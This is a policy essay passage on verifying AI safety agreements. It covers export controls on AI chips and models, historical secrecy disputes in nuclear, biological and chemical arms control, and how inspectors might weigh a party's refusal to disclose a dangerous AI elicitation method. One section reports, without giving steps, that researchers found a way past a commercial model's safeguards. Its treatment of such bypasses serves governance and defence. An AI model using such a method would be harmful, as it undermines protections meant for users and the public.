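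The November rule is mainly about computing power. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from avoiding the chip controls by renting machines abroad. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips abroad if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The institute has 24. A foreign institute of the same size could offer a Chinese partner time on its chips without reaching the limit, though a large international testing centre might exceed it.

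The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, since the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it more power over such services, but Congress has not passed it.

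Officials made a broader claim in June, in a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic about its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it suspended the models for everyone.

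The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its licence requirement applied to every foreigner. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mondaq contrasts this with opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Officials soon withdrew the controls, so the letter settled little about what the law allows.

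The dispute started with a safety finding. Mondaq cites reports that an American company told officials about a method researchers had found for getting past the models' safeguards. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined a demonstration and said it found only minor weaknesses, which other available systems shared. To have the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

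An institute that reported a similar finding could prompt a letter like this restricting the model it was testing. Its German and Indian staff would lose access to the model, perhaps halfway through the project. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such controls can also cover internal tools that automatically send requests to the model, so the institute might have to check its coding assistant too. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, equal to a fifth of the institute's 90-day project.

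### Sharing with allied governments

In September, Britain's AI Security Institute learned that it could quickly lose access to new American models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that the Trump administration had asked both companies not to give the agency new models before American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the agency Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. But the agency had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

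In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the agency would again be able to test models before release. He says in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Trump's spokespeople had not responded to a request for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

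It is still unclear whether the unpublished testing framework under Executive Order 14409 contains such a limit, as Conner noted. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy for every new frontier model, but that doesn't show that the framework requires it. Companies complied, at least in part, with what the reports describe as a request, so the absence of a written ban would not guarantee access. An inspectorate that employs both Chinese and British staff would need a right of access in the agreement itself.

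### The Dutch licence for a flu paper

European rules can require a licence even when the author wants to publish everything. Ron Fouchier's research on H5N1 bird flu at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam went before the American biosecurity board. In 2012, the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*, because European Union export rules covered the virus and the technology for producing it. He applied under protest in April and received the licence within days, but Erasmus MC still went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

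The European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013, a district court in Haarlem decided that neither exemption applied, because it thought the research had a practical aim and the paper contained more than was already public. In July 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. It did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to publish such a paper, so that question is still open.

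The institute declared a practical aim, to tell the developer whether its model needed stronger safeguards. Under the 2013 reasoning, a European institute's research with such an aim could fail to qualify as basic research even if the institute withheld nothing. In the United States, a manuscript that an author sends to a journal for open publication counts as published, so the same paper would be easier to submit there. An agreement that only copied the American exclusion would leave European institutes exposed to export controls.

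### Nuclear data, secret patents and the *Progressive* case

Export law usually regulates who receives information, but American nuclear law can make information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of restricted data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, including work by private citizens. Lawyers call this information "born secret". Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that private companies could receive some of the data and build a civilian nuclear industry, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes.

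A similar category for AI would be hard to define. An official can recognise a bomb design from its subject, but the institute's method may consist of ordinary sentences that are dangerous only when given to a particular model. Under a born-secret rule, the staff might commit an offence by discussing those sentences before they had tested what the sentences did.

Patent law offers a narrower form of secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret for renewable periods of up to a year. It has issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography. The orders apply only to inventors who seek a patent, so the institute could avoid one by not applying. The annual renewal and the inventor's right to seek compensation would be useful in an AI agreement. An institute that loses a publication or a grant because of a restriction might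 reasonably ask for compensation too.

In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had no security clearance and had used unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge temporarily banned the article. Other people then published similar information, the government dropped the case as moot, and the magazine printed the article. The Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret rule violates the First Amendment. The ban lasted about six months, which would be enough time for an AI developer to strengthen its safeguards, but it also drew national attention to the article.

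### A licence exception for inspectors

The simplest remedy would be to let institutes show inspectors dangerous material without applying for a licence each time. American export rules already contain a licence exception, called GOV, for certain exports to the International Atomic Energy Agency, its European counterpart Euratom, and the OPCW. It mainly covers the equipment and software that inspectors need for their work, and the technology to operate and maintain them. An AI inspectorate would need the exception to cover findings as well, which would be a much greater concession.

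| Term | Invented rule |
|---|---|
| People | Inspectors whom the inspectorate has named, and foreign staff whom the institute lists in its declaration |
| Material | Methods, tasks and logs from the declared project |
| Use | Checking compliance; inspectors may not pass the material to any government |
| Start | The day the inspectorate accepts the declaration |
| Withdrawal | Six months' notice; officials may suspend one named person at once, with written reasons |

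The starting date matters because an institute that applied for permission only after finding something would reveal the finding by applying. The withdrawal rule matters because the Commerce Department changed Anthropic's legal position with one letter. An exception that exists only in regulations could be changed the same way, so Congress should write it into the law implementing the agreement. Other governments would have to do the same. For example, China's export-control and state-secrets laws could stop a Chinese institute from reporting to an American inspector.

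A Congress that distrusts China is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read American intrusion methods, even if they promise not to pass them on. The exception would be easier to pass if American and Chinese inspectors saw only the records and the reruns, and inspectors from other countries read the method when necessary. This arrangement would conflict with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors working side by side.

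An alternative is to widen the fundamental research exclusion so that it still covers findings the review board has restricted. This would protect the institute's foreign staff without any list of names. But the exclusion does not limit who may receive the information. If it covered a method the board had ordered withheld, export law would not stop an employee from giving that method to a foreign intelligence service. The exception is therefore more suitable for the method, while the exclusion is adequate for the score and the published report.

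Neither remedy works if officials classify the method, since an export exception does not give a foreigner access to classified information. A government that wanted to hide a weapons project could classify its files and tell the inspectorate that the law forbade sharing them. The agreement should therefore say that classification does not end the duty to report. It could let a government choose between review by a few cleared inspectors, as with the Libyan bomb designs, and a check that does not reveal the method. If the government refuses both, the project should lose its exemption.

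### Free speech and orders not to publish

American courts are very reluctant to let the government ban a publication in advance, a practice lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. Courts have also extended First Amendment protection to technical material. In the 1990s, the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court in California ruled in his case in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed in another case that the First Amendment protects it.

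A treaty does not remove this limit, because the Supreme Court has held that international agreements cannot override the Constitution. To stop an independent researcher who discovered the institute's method from publishing it, the government would need a strong case, and probably evidence of direct and serious harm. In the earlier invented example, publication would cause $19 million of expected harm, but the Pentagon Papers ruling suggests that an average like that would not persuade a judge. A method that helped someone make a pathogen would give the government a stronger argument, closer to the one it made about the hydrogen bomb.

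The review board's authority has a firmer legal basis if the institute consents to it. In 1980, the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to let the agency review his writing before publication. An exempt institute could make a similar promise in return for permission to do work that the agreement otherwise restricts. The promise should specify what the board can withhold, for how long, and how to appeal, because a judge is more likely to enforce a narrow promise. Every employee who will know the method should also sign, since one who has promised nothing could resign and publish.

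Courts protect public speech more clearly than private transfers of technical details to a foreign official. An institute that wanted to show the inspector its method in confidence, without a licence, could not count on the First Amendment and would still need the exception.

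## Telling a real danger from an excuse for secrecy

If an institute says export law forbids showing its method to an inspector, a lawyer can check whether that is true. A claim that the method is too dangerous to show is harder to check, because the best evidence for it is the method itself. The claim may be true, but a party that wants to hide a breach, protect a trade secret, avoid embarrassment or keep a military advantage would probably cite danger too, since that is the excuse an agreement is most likely to allow.

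### What each motive looks like from outside

Inspectors can't observe a motive. They can observe what a party withholds, from whom, and what it offers instead.

| Motive | What the party withholds | What else inspectors might see |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger | The method, the tasks and the full logs | It has warned the developer and network defenders, limits who on its own staff may read the method, and suggests another way to check |
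| Hiding a breach | Hardware records, funding details and access to staff as well | Explanations that change, logs that don't match the chips' records, delays before visits |
| Trade secrets | Whatever a competitor could use, dangerous or not | It accepts a neutral reader who promises confidentiality but objects to one with ties to a competitor |
| Embarrassment | Failures, low scores and internal disagreements | The material would be of no use to an attacker |
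| Military advantage | The method, even from people who could fix the weakness | The developer has had no warning, while the party's own armed forces or spies have the method |

These signs are only suggestive. An honest institute can lose records through carelessness, and a weapons programme could warn the developer about one method while keeping a better one for itself. If the explanation for secrecy changes, as the American government's did for its AI testing framework, that is only a reason to ask more questions.

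Biologists have the same difficulty, because the Biological Weapons Convention defines a breach largely by its purpose. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) proposes judging intent by four kinds of indicator: technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Holding dangerous agents without a good reason counts as a technical risk, for example, and having a biosafety committee counts as oversight. A party that refuses to disclose would presumably do badly on transparency whatever its motive, so inspectors would have to rely on the other three to tell an honest refusal from a dishonest one.

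### How much a refusal should raise suspicion

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 parties (5%) are cheating. Cheats refuse 80% of requests for information and honest parties refuse 10%. If inspectors ask everyone once, 40 cheats and 95 honest parties refuse, so the chance that a party which refuses is cheating is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

If honest parties refused half of all requests, 475 of them would refuse alongside the same 40 cheats, and the chance that a refusing party was a cheat would be only about 8%. All these rates are invented.

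| Honest parties that refuse | Chance of cheating after a refusal | Chance of cheating after disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 8% | 2.1% |

A refusal is therefore more informative when the rules give honest parties little reason to refuse. A licence exception for inspectors would remove some of those reasons, and so would letting an institute hand over the log summary without the transcripts. The rules can do little about the starting suspicion, which varies between governments. With a 10% honest refusal rate, an ally whose suspicion began at 1% would be right to raise it to 7.5% after a refusal, while a rival that began at 20% would be right to raise it to 67%.

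If refusing to hand over a file carries serious consequences, cheats may hand over a doctored one instead. Once cheats refuse no more often than honest parties, a refusal is no longer evidence of cheating, but inspectors can compare the files they receive with the hardware records.

Even honest researchers currently disclose too little for silence to be good evidence of dishonesty. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that one met the test for transparency and disclosure. None cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person scored it, so the true share of transparent papers could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, but even at 40%, most papers would fail the test.

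### The American biodefence projects of 2001

Governments also keep quiet about work they consider lawful. On 4 September 2001, the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret American projects.

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, after its spies had failed to find or buy a real one.
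- In Bacchus, a Defense Department agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy.
- In Jefferson, the Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

None of the three appeared in the United States' yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. Tucker writes in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the United States had long presented those declarations as the standard for other countries.

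Officials defended the projects as lawful. The convention allows protective work, and the government said it had to understand the weapons to defend against them. Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said all the work had gone through legal reviews and congressional briefings, according to USINFO's *Defense Department Report, September 4* (2001). The model bomb had no fuse, the tests of both the bomb and the factory used harmless substances, and the Pentagon had not yet made the anthrax strain. Secrecy also had a security purpose, because a description of the work could show terrorists where American defences were weak.

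Critics first disputed whether the research was legal. The convention allows small amounts of germs for peaceful purposes, but many scholars read its ban on weapons and delivery systems as unconditional, so that a cheating country could not assemble the parts of a weapon and call them defensive. Some American officials had made the same argument. Miller and colleagues report that a review led by a White House lawyer approved Clear Vision, but that officials could not agree when they debated it again after the tests. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, formerly the top lawyer at the government's arms-control agency, called the official reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in negotiating the convention, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal" and said that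 it should have been open.

The government's explanations also conflicted. Officials told the Times that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason President Bush had recently rejected a plan for inspections under the convention. Asked whether this was true, Clarke said "Absolutely not", though she added that the plan would have made biodefence very hard. The ambassador who announced the rejection argued that inspections would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Clarke said officials had thoroughly briefed other agencies, but the Times's sources said nobody had told the White House about the factory.

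Tucker adds that the administration seemed to justify the omissions by implying that the declarations covered only the Defense Department. This might have excused omitting the CIA's bomb, but not the factory, which belonged to a Defense Department agency.

The physical evidence fits a defensive programme, so the party refusing to disclose was probably honest. Danger explains only part of the refusal. It is a good reason to withhold the bomb's design and the test results, but a weaker reason to hide that the factory existed, since the project's point was that anyone could build one. Some officials had also feared that other countries would mistake the work for a revived weapons programme, a motive closer to embarrassment than to danger. The anthrax plan was the hardest to declare, because even one line about it would have revealed doubts about the vaccine.

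Tucker wanted the United States to list every biodefence project, including classified ones, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. For the bomb, an entry might have read: "One model of a foreign device, without a fuse, tested with harmless substances; design and results withheld." Tucker also opposed much of this research because he thought it would worsen the arms race it was meant to guard against, but a government could publish such a list without sharing that view.

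International reaction was muted, and the attacks of 11 September soon took over the news. But a European official told Brugger that other countries would now find it easier to pass off questionable work as biodefence. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had secretly run the same projects. Each secret of this kind makes refusals by honest governments more common, so the next government that refuses, for whatever reason, looks less suspicious.

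### The silence over Novichok

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) write in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not raise them in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Naming them could have exposed the governments' intelligence sources and might have encouraged others to make a new class of poison. Schedule 1, the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, therefore left out Novichoks.

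The convention banned Novichoks anyway, because it prohibits using any chemical's toxicity to harm people. But a state that made small amounts for protective research did not have to declare them, although it would have had to declare a listed agent. Inspectors also lacked information. Kelle (2022) reports in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that when the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, they had nothing that could confirm claims about the agents. In 2018, they still found no verifiable information in the open literature on detecting the agents, protecting people from them or treating victims.

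The danger argument had weakened by then, though it had not disappeared. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet weapons chemist, had published chemical structures in a book in 2008. The U.S. State Department (2009) told American diplomats, in instructions that later leaked, to avoid any substantive discussion of it. Published accounts of the structures disagreed, so a government that confirmed some of them would have shown weapon-makers which ones to try, even though anyone could buy the book. Governments could have reduced this risk by telling the OPCW in confidence, under its existing rules for highly protected documents. The other reason for secrecy, protecting spies, would have needed a separate justification because it did not depend on whether the chemistry was dangerous.

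In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain accused Russia, which has always denied carrying out the attack or researching Novichoks. In a paper filed with the OPCW in April 2018, Russia said it had declared all its chemical stockpiles and destroyed them under inspection. The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* suggests such denials reflect a narrow reading of the law, under which the programme broke no agreement and nobody had to declare the agents.

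Russia proposed that Britain use the convention's formal clarification procedure, in which one government asks another to respond to a suspicion. Britain did not, Kelle notes, and instead asked the OPCW to take its own samples. Independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but this did not show who had used it. A month after the accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the agents originated. It said it had finished destroying its declared weapons. The real motive could be the stated one, or it could be that demolition would spare Russia from declaring the site under any new rules, as Costanzi and Koblentz point out.

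The silence about Novichoks ended soon after someone used one as a weapon. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia responded with its own list, which included chemicals that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. After Russia dropped one of its five proposals, the member states adopted both lists by consensus in November 2019. This was the first change to the schedules, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

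Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it was not on the new list, although it combined features of several listed chemicals. An AI agreement that listed dangerous methods could fail in the same way, because someone could change a few prompts and have a method that isn't on the list. It would be safer to define the duty to report by effect, so that it covers any method that sharply increases a dangerous ability.

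Governments that withheld the information had no deadline for reconsidering. With a review date, they would have reconsidered the restriction when Mirzayanov's book appeared, ten years before the Salisbury poisonings. They might still have kept the structures out of the public schedules, but they could have considered whether hospitals and laboratories needed to receive them in confidence.

### One reason for each omission

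AI companies have openly given mixed reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Both reasons are plausible, but readers could not tell which applied to which omission. A competitor would obviously want to know the hardware and data, but it's less clear how a criminal would use them. A full account of the training method might help both a rival company and a hostile government.

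Some developers now explain each redaction separately. Anthropic marked each cut in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and explained it to METR, the outside reviewer. METR found that one passage withheld as intellectual property contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. Nobody could have found such a mistake in OpenAI's single sentence about competition and safety. California now requires developers to justify redactions in their safety documents. But practice is uneven, since METR did not mark every omission in a wider report on several companies.

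Navaie's proposal uses the same disclosure levels for dangerous material and commercial secrets, but the form that a committee must sign asks who could misuse the material and how. A company that wants to protect a harmless trade secret has no honest answer, so it has a reason to invent a threat. An agreement should have a separate form for commercial secrets, with a lighter test and no claim of danger. The remaining claims of danger would then be easier to check and more credible.

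### Answering a refusal

Suppose an inspector can't tell from the invented institute's records whether its staff retrained the model, so she asks to read the elicitation method. The institute's government refuses, saying the method is too dangerous to show.

The government should have to prove its case, because it knows what the method is and the inspector doesn't. It should also have to show that letting this particular inspector see the method is dangerous. On the earlier invented figures, publishing the method would cause $19 million of expected harm, but showing it to one inspector would cause about $190,000, so the harm from publication is not a reason to refuse her. Evidence that she works for a foreign intelligence service would be a better reason, and the government could then ask for another inspector. It should not have to prove that no weapons programme exists, since nobody can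 prove that. It would only have to justify the refusal and offer another way to answer the question.

#### A log of refusals

Navaie warns that an exception for dangerous material can become a cover for selective secrecy, which is one reason the proposal includes a public log of restrictions. Researchers would also have to explain how a qualified reader could get access. An entry for the institute might read: "Elicitation method, one document; danger of misuse; testing specialist may read on site; review on 19 September."

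The inspectorate should keep its own log of every request and response. The calculation above depends on how often honest parties refuse, which nobody has measured for AI research. After a few hundred requests, the inspectorate could use the log to estimate that rate roughly, at least for parties that later inspections cleared. Inspectors could also see whether one government refuses five times as often as the others, or claims danger only for projects its defence ministry funds.

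A log omits projects that nobody declares, just as the American declarations omitted some, and a party can flood it with vague entries. Its public part could also reveal a finding, so the detailed entries should go to the inspectorate and the public should see only totals.

#### A private reading by a neutral

The inspector only needs to know whether the method involves retraining, so someone else can answer. Under the invented review board's rules, a testing specialist has already read the method at the institute, and she could tell the inspector without describing it. If she found that the claim of danger was exaggerated, she could say so, and the government could appeal to a new panel before anyone else saw the material.

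This works only if both sides trust her and she is free to disagree. In Salisbury, the OPCW could confirm Britain's claim because it took its own samples and several laboratories analysed them separately. Two specialists could do something similar in the institute's case by answering the same question without consulting each other. But they can examine only the method the institute shows them. If the staff hand over a harmless substitute, specialists who only read it in private will confirm a false account, so they should watch the method produce its 45% result before they answer.

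#### Managed access

Some doubts require a site visit. In a managed-access inspection, the host may shield sensitive items but must still answer the question about compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this approach for its short-notice "challenge inspections". The host may cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

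Staff at the institute could cover the prompts on their screens while inspectors choose 20 logs at random. The inspectors would compare those logs with the institute's filed codes and the chips' records, and software could screen the code for retraining. If these checks answer the question, no outsider needs to see the method.

Scher notes that the host has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no government has ever demanded one. Governments seem to fear that an inspection would expose unrelated secrets, and that it would damage the OPCW if it found nothing. After three decades without a challenge, the first would look like a grave accusation. Inspectors could avoid this by routinely making managed visits at random intervals, so that a visit prompted by a refusal would look much like any other.

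*Article X* of the draft AI treaty proposes a stronger version. A majority of the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the government requesting the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors, from lists the inspectorate maintains.

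Two of these terms suit chips better than files. Searching vehicles would stop someone from driving away with a rack of processors, but staff could erase a folder in seconds, so inspectors would depend on the codes and hardware records that the institute had filed earlier. The article also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country unless the Council votes to change the number. If inspectors made 200 requests a year in one country and parties refused 10%, checking every refusal would use all 20 inspections. A government hiding one weapons project could use them up deliberately by refusing 20 harmless requests first.

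#### When to hold a refusal against a party

An adverse inference means treating a refusal as evidence of a breach. In the example with 1,000 parties, a single refusal raises the chance of cheating to 30%, so treating every refusal as a breach would be wrong about seven times in ten. Other governments made that mistake about Iraq's obstruction of inspectors after the Gulf War.

When parties refuse access, inspectors can learn more by offering managed access and seeing who refuses that too. Suppose 90% of the honest parties that refused would accept managed access, but only 20% of the cheats would.

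| Response | Cheats | Honest parties | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to disclose, accepts managed access | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |
| Refuses both | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |

Even if honest parties refused half of all first requests, a party that also refused the alternative would have about a 40% chance of using secrecy as an excuse, still higher than before. Offering an alternative helps most where secrecy is common, because honest parties can accept it without revealing what they want to protect. Asking for the same document twice would not help in this way, since a party with a good reason to refuse would refuse again.

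The penalty can also be milder than a finding of guilt. The inspectorate could suspend the project's exemption until the party accepts one of the alternatives. Suppose that letting a cheat continue does five times as much harm as wrongly suspending an honest project. Suspension is then worthwhile whenever the chance of cheating is above one in six, and a first refusal is enough to meet that threshold. Waiting for the second refusal would still do only about half as much harm in total, even if the managed inspections caught none of the remaining cheats. Suspending all 135 parties at the first refusal would wrongly stop 95 honest projects. Waiting would stop 9.5 honest projects and leave eight cheats running, which does as much harm as 40 wrongful suspensions.

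Waiting is the better rule only if the wait is short, because a cheat could use six months of argument over who may inspect to finish its work. The invented institute's government might get 14 days to accept either the specialist's reading or a managed visit, and no reply would count as a refusal. If it refuses, the project stops and the inspectorate tells the other governments which question remains unanswered, without accusing anyone of building a weapon.
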